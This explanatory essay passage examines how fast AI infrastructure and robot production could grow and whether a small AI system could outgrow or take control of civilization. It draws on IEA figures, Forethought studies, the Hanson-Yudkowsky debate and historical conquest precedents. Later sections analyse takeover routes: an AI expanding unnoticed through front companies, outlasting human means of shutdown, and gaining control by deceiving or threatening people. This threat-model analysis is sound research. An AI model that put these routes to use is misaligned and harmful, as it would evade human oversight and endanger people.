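Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 percent more. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' total use will roughly double in five years, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The agency expects AI data centres to triple their use by 2030, which means doubling about every three years. By November 2026 the agency had raised its 2030 projection for all data centres to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

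The world as a whole is not short of new electricity, but getting it to a particular site is difficult. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable sources will add about 1,000 terawatt-hours every year, enough in a single year to cover all the electricity data centres are likely to use in 2030. However, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

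Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. They then have to wait for turbines, and they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre draws to supply it reliably. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is faster for the industry as a whole.

Even so, some construction is already very fast. The agency's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, doubling in 11 months or less. This growth started from a small base, and developers could use existing chip plants and grid connections. Once they have used up that spare capacity, growth has to slow unless suppliers can expand just as fast.

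### When software has to wait for hardware

A shortage of infrastructure can delay an AI even when its software is ready. Burtsev, who compared AI research to an epidemic, adds this to his model with one condition. Let C_req be the compute that a certain level of capability requires, and C_phys the compute that the available infrastructure supports. An AI of that level can run only if

C_req ≤ C_phys.

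He defines physical headroom, H, as C_phys divided by C_req on the day the software reaches AGI. If H is 8, there is eight times as much compute as AGI requires. If H is below 1, AGI is delayed until enough compute is built.

In Burtsev's examples, superintelligence requires 100 times as much compute as AGI, and infrastructure grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28 percent. Infrastructure can then support superintelligence t years after the software reaches AGI, where

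H × e^(0.25t) = 100, so t = 4 ln(100/H).

He applies this to the scenario with a recursive gain of 3, in which the software reaches AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence after 24.7. The dates below follow from his parameters if the software keeps improving while it waits.

| Headroom H | Years until AGI can run | Years until superintelligence can run | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
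| 8 | 12.9 | 24.7 | None |
| 2 | 12.9 | 28.5 | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 14.1 | 32.5 | 7.7 years |

The same shortage matters far more when software improves faster. With a recursive gain of 15, the software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year. Even with a headroom of 8, the hardware would take ten years if it grew by 28 percent a year. But that is much slower than the recent growth in AI chips. If compute tripled every year, the hardware would take only 2.3 years.

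Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. In this part of his model, a hardware shortage keeps a capable AI from running but does not weaken the feedback between AI and research. A real laboratory short of chips would also run fewer experiments, so its software would improve more slowly.

### The industrial explosion

Burtsev fixes the speed of construction in advance, but an AI that could do the building itself might build faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), a study for Forethought, describes three stages in which this could happen.

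In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that good instructions could double what each worker produces, that better management could triple what firms produce, and that people who had lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The first two estimates rest on how much workers and firms differ today. Based on two studies of worker performance, the very best workers would produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Firms well above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

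Nobody has shown that instructions from an AI can turn an average welder into an excellent one. But the gain could also be larger than estimated. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* at LessWrong passed on an objection from the researcher David Manheim that the calculation assumes that ability is normally distributed. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying them would increase output by more.

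In the second stage, robots replace human workers, including those who make robots. Hadshar and Davidson expect the stock of robots and factories to double about once a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. The third stage is nanotechnology. Small machines can take in material faster for their size than large ones, so they can copy themselves faster.

### Why once a year?

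The yearly figure comes mainly from comparing what factories produce with what they cost. Let v be the value that a dollar of factories and machines produces in a year, s the share of output that goes into new factories and machines, and d the share of existing ones that wears out each year. If the output can take the form of whatever factories and machines are needed, they grow at the rate

g = sv − d.

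American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so v is 0.48. If 7 percent of the capital wears out every year and the owners reinvest a fifth of output, g is 2.6 percent and capital doubles in 26 years. If they reinvest everything, g is 41 percent and capital doubles in 20 months. Reinvesting everything would make little sense today because there wouldn't be enough workers for all the new factories, but robots would remove that limit. Hadshar and Davidson think AI control could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, though they consider the basic calculation somewhat optimistic.

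Treating manufacturing as a single industry ignores the fact that some factories, such as bakeries, can't make machine tools. Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, avoided this problem in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by using official tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He applied von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when it makes all its own inputs, including its workers. He found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays. Assuming that robots and chips were ten times more expensive hardly changed the result, because they were a small part of total output. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months.

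Binder's tables describe American industry in 2017, when people did the work. Robots might need different and more expensive factories, or simpler ones without lighting, canteens and safety rails. The largest assumption is that AI can do everything a factory worker, electrician or crane driver does.

Another method is to calculate how soon a robot could earn its own price. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would do so in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Building another robot would take longer, because it also requires a factory, tools and materials, and because a robot's wage will fall as more robots compete for work. Hadshar and Davidson start from an estimate of about five months, lengthen it to between one and two years for reasons like these, and then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the people who now design robots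 and manage their production. They give this method less weight than the comparison of factories with their output.

### Could the doubling time shrink to weeks?

Costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time. Hadshar and Davidson estimate from data on other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for this to happen. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

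Living things show that complicated machines can copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Hadshar and Davidson base their limit on how fast robots could eventually double on the animals, because animals have brains and can do more varied work than bacteria. A reader on LessWrong asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and thought a superintelligence could probably do better.

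The comparison with animals can also overstate how fast robots could multiply. Fruit flies eat sugar and yeast, which other organisms have already made for them, while a robot economy would have to start from rock, air and sunlight and make every part itself, including chips. Rats are good evidence that physics allows fast copying, but poor evidence that it can be done with steel, concrete and silicon. Concrete, for example, takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength, so an economy that doubled every month would need to build in some other way.

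Learning curves become unreliable when extended too far. Hadshar and Davidson extended theirs until robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to power 100 trillion humanoids. At that point, their middle estimate of the doubling time was a few hours, and their most aggressive estimate was less than a second. No factory can copy itself in a second, so the steepest curves must flatten long before then.

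### Robots today

People are already increasing robot production, though unevenly. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* estimates output in 2025 as follows.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |

Humanoid robots double fastest, but 16,000 is such a small number that a few new production lines can double it. Robot arms are an established product, and their makers have grown slowly because every new task used to need expensive programming. Wars give some idea of how much faster a determined society could expand production. In the most comparable cases, including American mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Epoch AI calculates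 that, with the same speed-up, four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months and more mature types every 10 to 16 months. These figures assume that people run the factories, so they are a conservative guide to what AI could do. They also show that human industry can come close to doubling a single product every year, which is much easier than doubling everything at once.

Carl Shulman, who has advised the foundation where Binder works, bases his case for rapid growth on labour. He starts from the same eighteenfold figure for chip research as Thorstad, but thinks the growing difficulty of that research would hardly matter if every doubling of computing power also doubled the number of AI researchers. Shulman observes that a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, while better software can run immediately on every existing chip. He therefore expects gains in software to come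 before gains in physical production.

Like Kokotajlo, Shulman expects existing factories to supply many of the first robots. Car makers build about 90 million vehicles a year. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a robot 75 kilograms, the same weight of material would make 1.8 billion robots a year. Comparing by weight overstates how many robots these factories could make, because a robot needs far more small motors, gears and sensors per kilogram than a car does. But a twentieth of that number would still be 90 million robots a year, more than 5,000 times the number of humanoids manufacturers made in 2025.

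### What could slow it down

AI may lack the necessary skills for a long time. Binder compares watching the AI model Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but installing a high-voltage transformer or finding out why a chip plant has begun to produce faulty wafers is much harder. Much of this knowledge is held by people who have done the work for decades, and an AI can't download it. Binder answers that people whom robots replace elsewhere could do whatever robots can't. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn, but not for one that only a few hundred specialists understand.

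Scarce parts would slow growth most in the early years. Binder expects machine tools to run short first, since the economy has few to spare. Electricity would also grow slowly, because power stations and grids are already large and expensive. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after the arrival of AI that can do human work, and another two to double again. Minerals would limit growth less, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and an economy could spend several times as much on it without slowing down greatly. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up all fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year.

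Physical experiments also take time, as Mahoney pointed out. If an engineer changes one step in making a chip and has to wait three months for the finished wafer, ten rounds of improvement take two and a half years. Running more experiments in parallel could reduce the number of rounds, but not the wait for each. Growth with existing designs does not need such experiments, so this delay is a stronger objection to doubling times of weeks than to doubling times of a year.

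People may also refuse to have the factories near them. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion, according to the IEA. Binder replies that a project rejected by one state can move to another, and that a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that did not. But moving takes time, especially if the new site has to wait years for a grid connection, and competition between states helps builders less if voters everywhere oppose the projects.

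### Seventeen doublings

A stock of machines has to double about 17 times to grow 100,000-fold, because 2^17 is 131,072. How long this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|
| 5 years, roughly the projection for data-centre electricity | 85 years |
| 2 years | 34 years |
| 1 year | 17 years |
| 1 month | 17 months |
| 1 week | 4 months |

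In a real expansion, the doubling time would probably change, rather than staying fixed as in each row of the table. If the first doubling took four years and the second two, as Binder expects for electricity, and each later one took a year, 17 doublings would take 21 years. Learning could shorten this considerably. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the total would be just under six years. If it halved after every five, the total would be nine.

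How far AI infrastructure can grow also depends on its starting size. Data centres now draw about 55 gigawatts on average. About 17 doublings would multiply that a hundred thousand times, to 5,500 terawatts, and solar panels would have to cover about a quarter of the Earth's surface to supply it. The last doubling alone would require as much construction as all the earlier ones together. An expansion that began with a single factory could double 17 times and remain far below such limits.

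### Why growth slows down beyond the Sun

Machines that used all of the Earth's sunlight could still grow by moving into space, where the Sun's whole output is billions of times greater. Beyond the solar system, exponential growth cannot continue, because nothing travels faster than light. After t years, machines that set out from the Sun can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of ct, where c is the speed of light. Its volume is

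V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

A civilization can't expand faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and the matter and energy within reach grow at roughly the same rate. The region around the Sun has about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so a civilization starting here could reach at most roughly 0.017t³ stars in t years. Suppose it already uses all of the Sun's power and wants to double its supply every year. After ten years it would need the power of about a thousand suns, but even at the speed of light it could have reached only about 17 stars. After twenty years it would need about a million suns and could have reached fewer than 140 stars.

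Cubic growth never stops by itself, but its annual rate after t years is 3/t, which keeps falling. The rate is 3 percent after a hundred years, about that of today's world economy, and 0.3 percent after a thousand. Real growth would be slower because spacecraft travel below the speed of light and need time to build after they arrive. Our galaxy is also a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows more nearly with the square of time than the cube.

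### Could it happen without consent or notice?

Suppose an AI starts with a one-megawatt data centre, enough for roughly 700 H100s, and doubles it 17 times. After ten doublings it draws about a gigawatt, nearly as much as the largest known AI site. After 17 it draws 131 gigawatts, more than twice the average consumption of all the world's data centres today. The first few doublings would look like the growth of an ordinary business, but the later ones could not stay secret, since analysts already follow AI sites by satellite. Such sites are also rarely remote. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people.

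People could notice the buildings without knowing what they were for or who controlled them. An AI could work through companies whose directors believed they were serving ordinary customers, and a government that saw a new factory would have no reason to stop it. If people became alarmed when the expansion had reached 1 percent of its final size, fewer than seven doublings would remain. Those would take between six and seven years if each doubling took a year, but about seven weeks if each took a week.

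Growth on this scale is much more likely to begin with people's consent. At least 37 American states offer tax incentives for data centres, and the companies that build them want the centres to grow. An AI that expanded against everyone's wishes would need suppliers to sell to it, grid operators to connect it and police to leave it alone. In the first stage of an industrial explosion, human workers could halt production by striking. Once robots ran the mines, power stations and chip plants as well, a strike would no longer work, and people would need another way to shut the machines down.

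## Could a system smaller than civilization outgrow it?

An AI that doubles its hardware seventeen times outgrows civilization only if the rest of civilization grows less in the meantime. The AI also needs supplies, and at first all its suppliers are part of the civilization it would have to overtake.

### How long it takes to draw level

Suppose an AI has 0.1 percent of the world's compute and doubles it every six months, while everyone else's compute doubles every two years. The others start with 999 times as much. The AI doubles twice a year and the others half a time, so it gains 1.5 doublings on them each year and draws level after

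t = log₂(999)/(2 − 0.5) = 6.6 years.

| Year | AI's share of all compute | AI's share of newly added compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 42% |
| 6 | 34% | 67% |
| 6.6 | 50% | 80% |

A smaller start makes little difference. An AI that began with 0.01 percent of the world's compute would catch up in 8.9 years. How fast everyone else grows matters much more. If everyone else's compute kept growing at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year (doubling about every seven months), the AI would need 36 years.

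The last column of the table shows the problem for an AI that has to buy its chips. If chipmakers expand only fast enough for the world's total to double every two years, then after 5.3 years the AI has a quarter of the total and needs every new chip to keep doubling on schedule. After that, its growth has to slow. It could still match the rest of the world combined about 14 months later, but only if no chips wore out and it got every new chip in that time.

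The AI also has to pay. Let S be its compute and R everyone else's, which grows at a rate g. Suppose the AI's customers pay it enough each year to buy new compute equal to a fraction m of R. Then

dR/dt = gR and dS/dt = mR,

and the ratio S/R settles at m/g. If R doubles every two years, g is 0.35. With m at 0.1, the AI ends up with 0.29 times as much compute as everyone else, or 22 percent of the total, and stays there. It overtakes the others only if m is larger than g, which means that its customers spend more on the AI than on expanding their own compute. An AI that made its own chips and electricity would escape this limit, because it wouldn't need customers. Whether a small system can outgrow a large one therefore depends heavily on how self-sufficient it can become.

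### Why Hanson expects progress to be shared

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson accepted that AI might make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one project would grow much faster than all the others. He called this question of "locality" the real sticking point between them.

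Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to improve its own work, including its work on better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could get far ahead of everyone else by using its tools to improve its tools, this team had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

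He expected the same of AI. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most basic design choices, from its content, meaning the many details it has accumulated. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and copy or buy each other's work, then the whole industry may grow quickly without any single project getting far ahead. A project could get far ahead only if it found many powerful improvements in architecture and kept them to itself. Twenty such improvements, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its abilities by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. Hanson thought this was far too little, because he estimated that taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky expected an AI to need only two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, which twenty doublings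 would provide, and to keep growing after that.

Hanson also thought that futurists underestimate how much people depend on each other. For instance, they imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although such colonies would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea, and hardly anyone wants to build them there. A small isolated group can do more today than it could a century ago, but the abilities of a small group that trades with the world have grown even more. An AI project that cut itself off to protect its secrets would lose the benefit of everyone else's discoveries.

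Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version of the argument. In it, Hanson argues that a tiny team with its AI would have to become better at some combination of innovation and theft than the rest of the world, which would also be innovating and guarding its property. He lists fifteen reasons for doubt, including that architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader objected that the works Hanson cites are less conclusive than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

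### Why Yudkowsky expects one project to pull ahead

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. If a company makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making its own researchers 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 percent. In his view, Engelbart failed for this reason, and because a mouse does not make anyone much better at designing the next mouse. To pull ahead, a project has to carry out internally as much as possible of the process that drives its growth. Yudkowsky's extreme example was a factory that builds with single atoms and can therefore copy itself and make its own solar cells. Its owner would no longer have to wait for chipmakers or power companies, so even a short lead could grow into a very long one.

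Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses two comparisons to explain why some leads grow and others shrink. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, largely because China could import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. The ancestors of humans moved further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool. For a lead to grow, then, the leader's improvements have to stay with the leader. Yudkowsky thought this might happen in AI, since projects might keep their methods secret or build systems so different that an improvement to one would be useless in the next. But he acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, and said that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

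He also argued that civilization is a weaker competitor than its size suggests. All human brains together might perform 10^26 operations a second, but few people do research, researchers spend years learning what others already know, and, like people in a firm, they share ideas slowly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against thousands of people who discussed and voted on their moves over the internet. Together they played far better than the best of them could alone, and they still lost. (Kasparov was reading their discussions, which Yudkowsky admits weakens the example considerably.)

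Suppose 80,000 people do AI research, one in every 100,000. At the earlier figure of 10^15 operations a second per brain, they perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second, about as many as 40,000 H100 chips. If an AI did as much with each operation as a brain does, it could match all human AI researchers combined with roughly 0.25 percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. The brain figure is very uncertain, and the AI would need more chips for experiments. The calculation also leaves out the AI's strongest competitors, which are other companies that have AI researchers of their own and the remaining 99.75 percent of the chips.

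So far, events fit Hanson's view of locality better. At the end of 2025 no developer used much more than a tenth of the world's AI compute, and none had left the others behind. Good ideas have also spread quickly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) cites OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A published graph of how o1 improved with more computation made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to build its R1 model. But people still made most of the decisions at these companies, and people change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends. If AI did all the research, fewer secrets might leak.

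### A large system has the advantage when growth accelerates

Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others peacefully. Its main argument starts from accelerating growth. If AI can do all kinds of work, a larger output pays for more AI workers, who produce a still larger output, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest version,

dY/dt = kY²,

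where Y is output and k describes how productive the economy's technology is. The percentage growth rate is then kY. A country with twice the output grows twice as fast, so its lead keeps widening.

By the same argument, an AI with 0.1 percent of the world's output would grow at about a thousandth of the rate of everyone else combined. To grow as fast as they do, it would need a k 999 times theirs, and it would have to stop them from copying whatever made it so productive.

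Trade makes it harder for even a large country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to do this alone, the other countries, which produce three-quarters, could trade with each other and grow faster as a bloc. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by itself. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce its output to a third of its previous level. A country that expected to double its output every few weeks might accept this.

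Forethought finds one objection most convincing, which is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might earn the most by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort and make everyone poorer in the short run, including Americans. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks would nearly stop once no person knew the secrets, and that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. The embargo condition implies that the small nation would still depend on others for supplies.

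Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion worth. If the company could double its stock every month for nine months before competitors caught up with its AI, it would have $512 trillion worth. If its stock instead doubled once a year, as Forethought expected soon after AI reaches the human level, it would have only $1.7 trillion worth after those nine months. Forethought called success unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and later raised its estimate because the company's AI might by then be far above the human level.

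### Is civilization the system that improves itself?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, went further than Hanson in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain by itself isn't very intelligent, because most of what makes a person capable comes from language, books, tools and other people. A child who grew up without them would achieve very little. No individual has designed a mind smarter than their own, but billions of people working over thousands of years have made civilization steadily more capable. On this view, civilization has been recursively improving itself for a long time, and an AI would be one more part of it. Chollet also thought that such systems don't explode. In his judgement, science advances at a roughly constant pace, even though it has far more researchers and better tools than it had a century ago.

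Yudkowsky replied the same year. One of his main points was that brains matter as well as surroundings. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn physics, so something about the human brain made civilization possible. He had already answered the point about science in his earlier paper. Writing, science and computers improved what people could do, but nobody has been able to use those gains to enlarge or speed up the human brain. Past growth is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the brain improved too.

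Both arguments have some force. Today's AI models got much of their knowledge from text that people wrote, as Chollet would expect. But copying a trained model also copies its knowledge, so the model depends on civilization more for chips and electricity than for knowledge.

Burtsev makes the idea of a larger self-improving system precise. His reproduction number R, which measures whether improvements lead to more improvements, can apply to a network of laboratories as well as to one. Each entry Kᵢⱼ in a table is the effect of an improvement at laboratory j on later progress at laboratory i. The network's R is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which improvements multiply each time they go round the whole network.

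Three laboratories can sustain growth together even if none could do so alone. For example, one unit of improvement at any of them might lead to 0.6 units of further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.25 at each of the other two. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.6, so its gains die out. But if all three make one unit of progress, each receives 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 units in the next round, so their progress amplifies itself.

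If one laboratory in this example keeps its discoveries secret while still learning from the others, the other two receive only 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 units per round, so their progress no longer amplifies itself. The secretive laboratory depended on their progress, so by hoarding its results to get ahead, it also stops its own progress from amplifying itself. That would not happen to a laboratory whose own reproduction number was above 1, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

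Burtsev compares closed laboratories, which share little, with an open network that puts 20 percent less effort into research. The first laboratory gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years in the open network, compared with 6.1 years among the closed laboratories. The closed laboratories gradually diverge, as Yudkowsky would expect. These numbers are illustrative too, so they show that such a network is possible, not that AI companies form one.

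If they do, the self-improving system includes many companies, their staff and the ideas that pass between them, so picturing the AI as a small system facing a large civilization is misleading. Limiting any one model or company might hardly slow this network. It would still be small compared with the world economy, and it could outgrow the rest of the economy even if no company within it pulled ahead of the others.

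Hanson and Yudkowsky both took this possibility seriously. Yudkowsky noted that AIs could trade improvements with each other but could not install them in human brains, so people might fall behind like a poor country that shuts out foreign investment. Hanson expected people to do better, because AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves and could not safely take those rights away from people. If people's share of income fell to 0.1 percent while the economy grew 100,000-fold, they would still be a hundred times richer. Hanson's argument depends on property laws that people might no longer be able to enforce.

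### Rabbits and conquistadors

A small population of living things can spread through a much larger system. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported 24 rabbits from England. By 1950 Australia had about 600 million, an increase of almost 25 doublings. By the farmers' rule that ten rabbits eat as much as one sheep, they ate as much as 60 million sheep, or about half the country's flock.

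The rabbits took the grass without paying for it, and farmers could not withhold it. A system that takes its inputs this way isn't bound by the ratio m/g, although the owners may fight back. The Australian government released a virus that killed most of the rabbits within a few years, but only in 1950, some ninety years after they began to spread.

We also remember successful invasions more easily than failed ones, which leave little trace. People had brought rabbits to Australia at least 90 times before Austin did, and those rabbits never overran the country. Alves and colleagues traced the invasion to Austin's rabbits in a 2022 genetic study. They suggest that his rabbits succeeded because they were partly wild, whereas most earlier ones were tame. Ecologists use a rough rule that one introduced species in ten establishes itself and one in ten of those becomes a pest. A small newcomer usually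 fails, but we can't easily tell in advance which one will succeed.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a modest advantage in technology and experience, together with skill at exploiting local quarrels, can be enough for a tiny group to gain power over a very large one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor, who ruled perhaps ten million people. Afonso de Albuquerque took the major trading port of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men.

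Historians give the conquerors much less of the credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and local allies. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed an Aztec emperor and a large part of the population. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought in the final siege of the capital, alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. The Inca empire had just been through a civil war. Restall also stresses that the conquests took far longer than in the legend, and an independent Inca state held out until 1572.

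Disease is a serious objection to using Mexico and Peru as precedents, since an AI would not bring an epidemic with it by accident. The objection doesn't apply to Afonso, who had no help from disease in Asia. The role of allies is a weaker objection. It explains how a small group could win, but Spain still got the empire even though the Tlaxcalans supplied most of the army. An AI might likewise gain power through companies or governments that thought they were using it against their rivals.

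A better objection is that these groups were small parts of large societies. Ships backed by a kingdom of several million people kept bringing Cortés more men, horses and weapons. An AI that had broken with its owners would have no such backing. Many expeditions also failed. Only four of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528 survived, and Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

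### Growing, taking control and doing harm

None of the three conquerors outgrew the society he attacked. Cortés did not produce more food or weapons than the Aztecs, and Pizarro's army was never as large as the Inca army. They gained control over resources that other people had produced and went on producing. A system smaller than civilization could therefore become dangerous without outgrowing it, and a limit on resources works differently for a system that takes control of existing resources than for one that outgrows civilization.

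Such a limit is most effective against an AI that has to outgrow everyone else through its own production. That AI needs more than half of the world's compute or output, so it has to pass through every stage in the table at the start of this section. Suppliers can see it taking 20 percent of all new chips, then 40, then 80, and they can stop selling to it. If it builds its own supply chain instead, the doubling time of factories and power stations limits how fast it can grow.

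An AI would need far fewer resources to control other people's resources than to acquire its own. If it gave orders to the managers of a chip company or the commanders of an army, it could use their resources without owning or building any. A cap on the AI's own chips would not cover machines that other people ran on its instructions. The closest parallel is Afonso's success, in which the Portuguese held a few ports and taxed passing ships without conquering the countries inland. The AI would still need enough resources to persuade, deceive or threaten the right people, and it would lose control if they stopped obeying. A resource limit can therefore keep an AI from gaining control in the first place, but it has little effect on how much the AI can gain after that.

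Causing harm can require even less. Smallpox killed far more people in Mexico than the Spaniards did, though the virus controlled nothing and produced only copies of itself. In 2017, Russian military intelligence aimed malware called NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and did damage that American officials estimated at $10 billion. How much harm a small system can do depends mainly on how vulnerable its targets are, and civilization's size doesn't protect it if all its parts share the same weakness.

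An AI that helped someone make a pathogen or write such a program might need only the single server it ran on. A limit on compute would prevent this only if it were low enough to keep a capable model from running at all. Vaccines, security patches and checks on who can order dangerous materials would protect people better. If an AI that depended on human suppliers caused a catastrophe, it would also damage its own supply of chips and electricity, but this gives it a reason to hold back only if it needs to keep running afterwards.
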